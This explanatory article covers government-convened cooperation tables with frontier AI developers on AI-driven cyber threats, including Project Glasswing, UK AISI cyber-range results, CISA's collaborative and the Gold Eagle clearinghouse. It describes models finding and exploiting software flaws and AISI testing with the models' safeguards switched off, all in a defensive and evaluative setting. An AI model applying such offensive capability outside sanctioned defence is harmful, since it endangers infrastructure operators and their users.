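# Government-convened cooperation tables with AI developers on security threats from frontier models

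## What a cooperation table is and why governments began to convene them

A cooperation table is a forum that a government convenes, once or regularly, where AI developers and public authorities deal with security threats together. The developers are companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. The other participants are a national cyber agency, often an intelligence service, and in many cases the operators of critical infrastructure (power, water, hospitals, banking and transport). The forums may be called councils, task forces or coordination groups, and some are set up by statute while others rely only on an invitation. The United States has run a public-private cyber forum since 2021, but the current wave began in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced a model that could find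 and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people.

At a cooperation table, governments and developers share information about dangers that come mostly from outsiders, such as criminal groups or hostile states. At a regulator's hearing, by contrast, a company answers for its own conduct and may face a penalty afterwards. A procurement contract obliges a developer to deliver a service to one paying agency. In an industry-only body like the Frontier Model Forum, developers exchange safety information without a public authority presiding. These arrangements can overlap in practice. The same government may regulate a developer and invite it to a table, and a memorandum of understanding between a ministry and a single developer (a written agreement on what the two intend to do together, usually without legal force) can serve many of the same purposes as a table.

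### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A case from the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) illustrates the basic vocabulary. wolfSSL is an open-source cryptography library, which is freely available code that other programs use to secure their connections, and it runs on billions of devices. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model behind the 2026 wave, found a vulnerability in it, a flaw that an attacker can use. The model then built an exploit, a working method of using the flaw. An attacker could use the exploit to forge certificates, the digital credentials that browsers use to recognise genuine websites, and so run a fake bank site that would look legitimate to a customer. wolfSSL has since received a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw.

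Anyone who learns of a vulnerability before a patch exists can attack every user of the product. Security researchers therefore practise coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker privately so that a fix is ready before the flaw becomes public. By convention, the finder publishes 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch. Users need those extra weeks to install the patch, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. The convention works best if nobody else finds the same flaw within the window. That was reasonably likely when finding flaws took rare expertise, but it becomes less likely as models make flaws easier to find.

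### What each side brings

The developer of an unreleased model is the first to know what it can do. Anthropic had been running Mythos Preview against real software for weeks before the public heard of it, and a government could hardly have learned the results in that period except from the company or its partners. Few people have the technical skill to judge such systems, and almost all of them work in the private sector, according to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a strategy paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

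Governments have information and powers that AI developers lack. Their intelligence services collect classified information about who is attacking whom, and with what tools. Their cyber agencies hear from victims about attacks that leave no trace in a developer's logs. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found attackers combining ready-made hacking frameworks with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. Anthropic and OpenAI cannot monitor a model that someone else published and that a criminal runs on his own hardware. Governments can also advise or give orders to the operators of grids and hospitals in a way that a software company cannot.

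In April 2026, Kertai and Castro argued in *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* that Washington had focused on protecting AI systems from attack and had done little about attackers who use AI against other targets. They wanted agencies, infrastructure operators and developers to jointly test models against realistic attack scenarios and share intelligence on new techniques early. They also asked Congress for $500 million in matching credits to fund the use of frontier models on critical or widely used systems.

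### Five things a table can do

Forums differ widely in ambition. Five functions cover nearly everything they attempt, and a given table may perform one of them or all:

- Share threat information. Developers report how attackers misuse their models, and agencies pass back what they see in incidents and intelligence, as far as secrecy rules allow.
- Handle vulnerabilities. When models turn up flaws by the thousand, someone has to check the reports, weed out duplicates, rank them and get them to the right maker in a sensible order. CSIS wants the US executive branch to act as a clearinghouse that sets such priorities.
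- Arrange pre-release access, i.e. a government's chance to test a model before the developer releases it. The natural tester is an AI security institute, a public body that examines models for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses.
- Give defenders access to capable models. A hospital or grid operator that can scan its own systems with the best model gains a head start on attackers who get something similar months later. Somebody has to decide who comes first.
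- Rehearse a crisis, so that officials and company staff have already worked through an AI-driven attack, and know whom to call and who may order what, before a real one arrives.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and the company had no safeguards it trusted to stop attackers from using such capabilities. It gave the model to selected defenders instead. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partners, all headquartered in the United States: the cloud and software companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom and Apple, the security firms Palo Alto Networks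 and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners were to share lessons with each other as far as they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days.

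Three early finds illustrate the model's skill. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model chained several vulnerabilities to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Maintainers have patched all of these flaws, so outsiders can check them.

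By 22 May, Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, but this total relies on the partners' own counts. The open-source figures are more informative because outside firms checked a sample. Mythos Preview had scanned over 1,000 projects and flagged 23,019 suspected flaws, of which it rated 6,202 high or critical. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical, so the model quite often overrated severity.

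Repair went far more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. The gap is partly because the 90 days had not run out, and Anthropic probably missed some fixes that maintainers didn't announce. But a severe bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, often volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Checking and fixing flaws had become harder than finding them, and no single developer can organise that work for a whole country's software.

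In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, this time with power, water and healthcare well represented (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The expansion followed weeks of work with the US government and industry. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. In October, Anthropic moved the members into a broader programme with three tiers of access for vetted security professionals.

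Glasswing is not a cooperation table, because a company convened it, chose the members and set the terms. This probably helps explain why governments wanted forums of their own. A state whose banks or grid operators were not members had to raise the matter with a private firm. In April, Anthropic itself had suggested that an independent body of private and public organisations might be better placed to run such work in the medium term.

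### Simulated attacks at the UK AI Security Institute

The British government had its own measurements within days. In an open letter of 15 April, technology secretary Liz Kendall told business leaders that her department's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found Mythos Preview substantially better at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. She also cited AISI's estimate that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with an earlier figure of eight, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*.

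AISI tests this with cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out an attack from beginning to end. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to control of a whole company network. AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the attack would take people 20 hours. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes another range, Cooling Tower, as a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The newest and most difficult range, Zero Energy, imitates the hardened network of a company that does sensitive commercial research.

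| Results published | Range | Model | Complete solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts |
| April 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | none |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3 of 10 |
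| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | none |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are easy targets because they have no active defenders, the model starts with a foothold inside the network, and it is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Even the model's failed attempts got far, and it completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* relates that GPT-5.5's success suggested the gains were not limited to a single model family. A government that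 talked only to Anthropic would therefore have had incomplete information.

Zero Energy partly answers the objection about soft targets. AISI spent five months on it with the American security firm SpecterOps, the NCSC helped review the security architecture, and nobody planted a way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists separate domains for corporate, management and research systems, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on the machines. The models began on an attacker's computer with a network connection and no login. They had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research domain's built-in administrator account. While doing this, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost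 $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

The test conditions favoured the attacker in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which matter because OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help. No human or AI team watched the network or responded to the intrusion. AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. A router error let the models pose as machines inside the network and skip the outer systems they should have had to break into first. Twelve solves in twelve runs is therefore good evidence of what the model can do when nobody stops it, but much weaker evidence of what an ordinary customer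 could get it to do. However, AISI thinks that bigger budgets, better tooling or a human guide could improve the results. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls the change since April a rapid advance, and that seems right even after allowing generously for the router error.

For most of the year, real attacks lagged behind those demonstrated in the laboratory. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months. Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that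 the same was true in early November, after a month in which the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities. Three weeks later the NCSC reported that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September, with incidents across several sectors. It added that the attackers were exploiting only familiar kinds of weakness that organisations had left open.

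## The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in the United States, 2021 to 2025

The United States already had a cooperation table when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber agency inside the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), opened the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in August 2021. Congress had ordered CISA that January to create an office for joint cyber planning, and CISA built the collaborative on that mandate. Membership was voluntary, and the first companies to join included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, AT&T, Verizon, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The government participants were the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command. AI developers joined later, as CISA took up AI security.

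The choice of founding members favored companies that see attacks first, such as cloud providers and security firms, which monitor thousands of customers' networks. Government and company analysts talked directly, often in shared chat channels, and CISA used what it learned to write public advisories or restricted bulletins.

A second channel, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), has passed indicators between the computers of agencies and companies in real time since 2016. Indicators are technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website. CISA removes the name of whoever supplied each indicator. The two channels overlap, since analysts also send machine-readable bulletins through the collaborative, but almost all the published numbers are about AIS.

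### Two exercises in 2024

On 13 June 2024 the collaborative ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an invented emergency and say what they would do at each stage. CISA announced the next day that more than 50 AI experts had taken part in the four-hour exercise at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. CyberScoop reported that 15 companies and several foreign cyber agencies participated. The companies included Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

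The scenario was a multistage incident involving an AI-enabled system. CISA withheld the details at the time and later posted the scenario online. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the exercise aimed to examine how companies respond to such an incident and to find out what they and the government would need to tell each other. It therefore treated AI mainly as a target of attack. An official from the collaborative told Axios that hackers could use AI to speed up and scale their attacks, but the scenario was not about that threat. Two years later, Kertai and Castro criticized federal policy as a whole for much the same emphasis.

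Participants concluded that an attack on an AI system needs a different response plan from an ordinary hack. In *Thoughts*, a personal blog post about the exercise, Lucas praised CISA for running it but found "information sharing" too broad a problem to solve as such. He wanted organisers to ask what specific data each party lacks, because that would also reveal what might motivate it to engage. The criticism is fair, because a developer that has noticed a stolen account and a hospital whose diagnostic software misbehaves need different things from an agency.

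The second exercise, in September 2024, focused more on procedure. CISA used it to test a playbook it had drafted after the first exercise, working with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were building AI into their operations.

### The AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook

CISA published the finished playbook on 14 January 2025, six days before the change of administration. The FBI, the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center and many companies helped write it. CyberScoop's *CISA’s AI cyber collaboration playbook aims to spur information-sharing* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA among the companies.

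The playbook asks developers to report confirmed incidents and vulnerabilities, and to report suspicious activity early, even if they cannot yet say what it means. For an incident, a checklist covers how the company detected it, which AI systems it affected, what technical traces the attacker left and what the company has done in response. CISA can then compare the report with others, warn those at risk and coordinate a response.

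Senders mark each item under the Traffic Light Protocol, a labelling scheme that security teams use worldwide:

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individual recipients |
| AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients, where they need to know (a stricter version excludes the clients) |
| GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

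These labels are a convention with no legal force of their own. A developer that marks a report AMBER is trusting a government agency and perhaps some competitors to respect the label. The playbook also did not require anyone to report. In a separate 2022 law, Congress created a duty for certain critical infrastructure entities to report cyber incidents and ransom payments, but that duty concerns attacks that have already happened. For early warnings about AI, CISA depended on companies' goodwill and on what their lawyers would allow.

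### The 2015 Act and its lapses

Those lawyers have to worry that a company reporting an attack may hand evidence to a customer who wants to sue, or to a regulator. A journalist may obtain the report under freedom-of-information law. Competitors that exchange information directly may face an antitrust claim.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from liability, including antitrust liability, when they share threat information with each other or with the government in the ways it authorises. It also exempts the information from federal and state disclosure laws, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) adds that sharing does not waive legal privilege, and that the Act limits the government's use of the information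 for regulatory enforcement.

The protection applies only if companies share for a cybersecurity purpose and first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. The law firm Wiley points out in *CISA 2015 Reauthorization* that liability protection for sharing with the government applies only to the DHS process, meaning AIS or a similar mechanism under the statute. It does not expressly extend to reports made directly to the FBI. A developer that raises a problem with whichever official it knows best may therefore be less protected than it assumes.

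The Act does not mention AI. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that the Act's existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). He would still like Congress to add terms such as "distillation attacks", in which someone queries a model on a large scale to train a copy of it.

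Congress wrote the Act to last ten years and has since kept it alive only in short stretches:

- It lapsed on 30 September 2025. The law that reopened the federal government revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, as Inside Privacy reported.
- It lapsed again at the end of January, and Congress renewed it in early February, according to CNAS (2026), the Center for a New American Security. The new end date was 30 September 2026.
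- A stopgap funding bill in September moved the date to 11 December 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported.

In early December 2026 the Act is therefore still in force, but it is due to expire within days. Hardly anyone in the dispute objects to the Act itself. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, refuses a long renewal unless it includes a ban on government pressure over online speech. He objects to CISA's past contacts with social media platforms. The Trump administration wants a plain extension. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked for ten years and cited AI systems that find and exploit flaws at machine speed. The House version of the annual defence bill contains such an extension and the Senate version does not, according to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh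 campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*.

CRS warned that without the Act companies may be less willing to share information, and that the market for some security services could even collapse. Daniel told Roll Call that information sharing had not changed much during the lapses, although the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting. But the longest lapse lasted only six weeks, and companies had good reason to expect a renewal, so a permanent expiry could have quite different effects. A table on frontier AI also depends on new entrants, since most developers have far less history with CISA than the telecoms and security firms do.

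### The end of the advisory council framework

The 2015 Act protects threat information and related defensive measures, but it gives little protection to meetings where officials and executives discuss priorities or plans. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally requires groups that give agencies collective advice to announce their meetings, admit the public and keep records open to inspection. Few companies would describe their weaknesses in meetings held under those rules.

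From 2006, agencies and infrastructure operators could meet in private through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council and agree on joint advice, because DHS had used a power in the Homeland Security Act to exempt the council from the 1972 law. DHS closed the council in March 2025.

Companies and CISA can still exchange facts without the exemption, because the 1972 law covers advice from a group, not every conversation with industry. Joint planning is more likely to fall under the law. If developers and grid operators met with CISA to recommend who should get a new model first, the group might well count as an advisory committee. The closure probably hurt the sector councils, which routinely relied on the exemption, more than the collaborative's daily exchanges between analysts. Still, it removed an existing legal framework for a cooperation table on frontier AI a year before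 the government needed one.

### What the auditors found

Before the 2015 Act, companies had no readily available way to share threat information, according to *Implementation of CISA 2015* by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. AIS gave them one. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, documents AIS's record.

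| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1,732,389 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10,281,582 |

Participation fell from a peak of 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024, which the inspector general blamed on inadequate outreach. The volume of shared items fell sharply in 2022 because one federal agency, which had supplied about nine million items, stopped sharing. The Record attributed the agency's departure to unspecified security concerns.

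The 2024 recovery came mainly from one security company, which joined in March of that year and supplied 89% of the items in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. Each share is about 4.4 million items, so the total very likely counts the same material twice. Without that company, the 2024 figure would have been roughly 1.5 million. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, and in 2025 CISA had not decided whether to keep it if the Act expired.

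Volume is a poor measure of usefulness. An earlier review, covering 2019 and 2020, concluded that the information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", as quoted in Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. CISA has since attached a score to each item so that recipients can filter out doubtful ones. Participants told the agency that they were troubled less by the quantity of information than by the difficulty of finding what mattered to their own sector. The private users who responded to the inspector general for the 2025 audit found AIS useful, but only 10 of 135 participants responded, and none was a federal agency.

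IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which combines reviews from seven departments and offices, was more favourable. It concluded that sharing had improved in 2023 and 2024 and found no case of agencies improperly sharing personal information. The two audits are compatible because the joint report mostly checks whether agencies followed the Act's procedures, and an agency can handle every indicator correctly while receiving few useful ones.

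Secrecy limits what the government shares with companies. Some agencies kept information within government for fear of jeopardising ongoing operations, and many could not move material from classified to unclassified systems, according to Mondaq's account of an earlier joint report. CISA gave a small number of infrastructure companies 2,315 classified indicators in 2023 but none in 2024, because it had decided that the programme's results did not justify its cost. Nearly 2,000 people in the private sector held active security clearances under the department's sharing programmes in 2024, so a lack of cleared staff does not explain the drop.

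These results apply only partly to frontier models. AIS distributes signs of attacks to everyone who subscribes, which is a bad way to handle thousands of unpatched vulnerabilities. That work needs a smaller group and people who can judge each report, which is closer to what the collaborative's analysts did. But the dependence on one or two big contributors is likely to recur, because only a handful of developers have models worth reporting on. In GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published in November, several experts still named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge for defenders who use AI.

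### A smaller CISA

CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025. The collaborative was vulnerable to cuts this large because its value came from staff who answered companies' messages, recognised patterns and wrote warnings. In September 2025 the agency's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, complained of "incomplete reporting" on its future and said it would keep facilitating the exchange of threat intelligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Agency Leader Prioritizes Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

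Companies still noticed a difference. Daniel told Roll Call in October 2026 that CISA had issued fewer alerts over the past year. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had meanwhile begun adding context to only some of the vulnerabilities it catalogues. He attributed both changes to lower "staffing and dollars". Alerts are a large part of what companies get in return for their own reports, so fewer alerts give them less reason to contribute.

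The White House has asked for deeper cuts to CISA, which has no place on the AI task force that the president announced in October 2026. *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reports that the Democrats, who won both houses in November, plan aggressive oversight of the budget cuts. They take over in January, after the 2015 Act's current expiry date.

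## The US order of June 2026: a vulnerability coordination group and tests before release

In spring 2026 the White House, rather than the shrunken CISA, questioned companies about the dangers of models like Mythos Preview. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House office for cyber policy under Sean Cairncross, emailed 11 questions to technology companies on 23 April and asked for answers by 1 May. On 28 April White House cyber officials met about 30 industry representatives, including people from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which led to two cooperation tables. One brings together AI developers and critical infrastructure operators to deal with vulnerabilities that AI models have found. The other is a voluntary scheme in which developers let the government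 test their most capable models before outside partners receive them.

### Questions that companies hesitated to answer

The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive obtained the April email. Some questions were easy, such as whether a company used AI to detect attacks. Others took more thought: how quickly it could fix known vulnerabilities, where existing information-sharing channels had gaps, and what the federal government could most usefully do. ONCD suggested a public-private consortium as one possibility. It also asked companies to list the networks, hardware and software they could not operate without, explain how they isolated those systems, and describe what would happen if an attacker got into them. A full answer would have shown anyone who stole it which systems to attack, and Cybersecurity Dive judged that companies were unlikely to share such details.

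ONCD apparently sent different questions to different companies. Politico obtained another list, which asked which systems a company had already tested with AI, which open-source projects deserved priority, and how to get fixes to infrastructure operators without alerting attackers. *White House presses tech companies for support on AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026), a Politico story reposted by the blog politicalnewsz1, reports that some recipients found the questions vague and some were uncomfortable disclosing internal security practices without a clear justification. Officials had asked people at the April meeting to sign non-disclosure agreements, which protected the discussion but gave companies no reason to hand over more. Anthropic had a further reason for caution because it was suing the administration over the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply chain risk. The accounts of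 reluctance come from a few anonymous people, so it is unclear how many companies held back.

On 13 May, House members asked Cairncross to convene a more regular federal-industry process for handling large volumes of AI-generated vulnerability reports, and to widen trusted defenders' controlled access to the models. The Office of Representative Latta published their letter as *AI Discovered Vulnerability Coordination Letter* (2026).

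The order that followed gave the leading role to the Treasury. Its secretary, Scott Bessent, had pushed for executive action because he worried that Cairncross was moving too slowly on risks to infrastructure and the financial system, according to Politico reporting cited by Lawfare. Large banks had also been among the first companies to use Mythos Preview. Trump delayed signing the order for two weeks over concerns that it might stifle innovation, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). The main change in those weeks was to how long the government could have access to models before release. A rejected May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in industry wanted 14. The signed version allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

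### Gold Eagle, the coordination group

Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and infrastructure operators, and told it to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. On 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, the White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse under the name Gold Eagle and said it had already begun receiving reports.

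The Treasury houses Gold Eagle, with support from the Pentagon, DHS and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that at the launch the administration did not say which agency would oversee daily operations, how it would protect sensitive data or how Gold Eagle would fit with CISA's existing programmes. A month later, CISA said it was helping to run the clearinghouse.

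The administration did not identify the companies in the group either. Anthropic has said that it would take part. A Reuters report, which Claims Journal published as *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), says the group brings together leading AI developers and providers of essential services. Cairncross told reporters that it included developers of open-source AI models, but he named none. Reuters listed Nvidia, Meta and the startup Reflection as American companies that offer such models. The White House's written statement mentions only open-source *software* partners, who maintain ordinary code, so it is unclear how far open-model developers are involved. Without them, the group would leave out the developers of models that criminals can run unmonitored.

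Officials and CISA have described enough of the process to follow a finding from model to patch:

1. Someone finds a flaw, perhaps with a model such as Mythos. The clearinghouse tries to coordinate this stage too, so that several teams do not spend their time scanning the same software.
2. The finder submits a report through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), an online platform that the government operates with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Anyone may use it.
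3. Gold Eagle's software checks the report, removes duplicates and helps to rank what remains.
4. If the report meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure, it becomes a case in VINCE. Analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has handled such cases for decades, can then take it up with the maker.
5. Engineers from industry and government decide which flaws are most urgent and work on fixes that operators can install with as little disruption as possible.
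6. The patch, or advice on how to manage without one, goes out to those who run the software.

In July, officials were still building a way to send details of flaws to the right people without leaks. Gold Eagle also cannot order a company to fix anything. According to ExecutiveGov, CISA says Gold Eagle supplements private vulnerability work rather than replacing it.

Little is known about Gold Eagle's output. The launch statement has no figures for reports received, flaws confirmed or patches issued, whereas Anthropic published such counts for Project Glasswing within about six weeks. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that, a month into Gold Eagle's operation, it was still unclear how much value it would create. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security, urged the government to record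 a baseline immediately, because otherwise nobody would ever know whether the clearinghouse had helped.

Moussouris saw value in a body that checks findings before they reach maintainers and routes each fix to everyone affected, but she doubted that CERT/CC had the money for enough analysts. Her concern is serious because Trump's order made its measures subject to available funds, and the White House described Gold Eagle as relying on existing resources. Reports could queue for weeks or months, even though the group is meant to speed things up. She was also sceptical about coordinated scanning, since researchers outside the group will scan whatever they like. She thought the government had a better chance of stopping its own agencies from duplicating each other's work.

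A central store of unpatched flaws is also an attractive target. An attacker who breaks into VINCE could get details of flaws in many products at once, instead of having to break into each maker separately. The government can reduce this risk with good security and quick patching, but the store becomes more valuable to attackers the longer flaws wait in the queue.

Other critics questioned whether Washington should be doing this at all. Companies had already launched several similar schemes:

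- Akrites, which the Linux Foundation runs with support from Anthropic, Microsoft and others.
- Athena, from the software security firm Chainguard, with partners including Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorgan Chase.
- Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat.

Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the security firm Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in. If it wanted a role, he said, it should restaff CISA, which Congress had chosen for the task. Moussouris added that the Treasury had no mission to coordinate vulnerabilities and lacked the trust CERT/CC and CISA had built with researchers.

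Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, was more positive, although his own company runs one of the alternatives. He expected most people to keep reporting flaws directly to the maker and to use the clearinghouse when a flaw needed national coordination. He also thought government had an important job in telling people about vulnerabilities and what to do about them. This seems the most realistic role for Gold Eagle. Industry schemes can probably reach maintainers at least as well as the Treasury can, but they lack the government's intelligence on likely targets. A water utility needs that intelligence if it can install only a few patches this month.

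The clearinghouse depends on companies being willing to contribute. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, said participation could be one of its biggest challenges. Gold Eagle relies on the liability protections of the 2015 Act, and a senior official told reporters at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without them.

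### Which models count as "covered"

The order's testing scheme applies to a "covered frontier model". Coverage depends on a model's cyber capabilities, which the government measures with a classified benchmark (a secret set of standard tests), and not on the computing power used to train the model, as in some AI laws. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA are responsible for developing the benchmark and setting the threshold, in consultation with several White House offices and the Commerce Department. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. These rules are in section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

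A developer cannot tell from public documents whether its model meets the threshold, so it has to ask. The framework is supposed to let developers ask while a model is still in development. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access under agreed terms on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. Officials and the developer then choose "trusted partners" together, who get the model early to protect critical infrastructure. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic had chosen its partners itself.

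The order's access period begins up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to *other trusted partners*, which may be well before the public gets it. News reports often describe the period as up to 30 days before release. Had the scheme existed in spring 2026, the government could have received Mythos Preview as early as 8 March, giving agencies 30 days to prepare before Anthropic announced its Glasswing partners. But the order sets no minimum period and does not require a developer to delay release if the tests go badly.

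The government was already testing models before release by another route. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart to Britain's AISI, had agreements with individual developers. In May it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had recently renegotiated theirs. The two schemes are easy to confuse:

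| | CAISI agreements | Framework under the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Voluntary agreement with each developer | Executive order and a voluntary framework |
| Main agencies | Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and CISA; the NSA director decides coverage |
| Companies named | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia in the August discussions |
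| Subject of tests | Security and capabilities | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Tests made public | More than 40 assessments completed by May 2026 | No figure |

The total of 40 comes from SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). It covers the CAISI agreements and is not evidence of testing under the June order.

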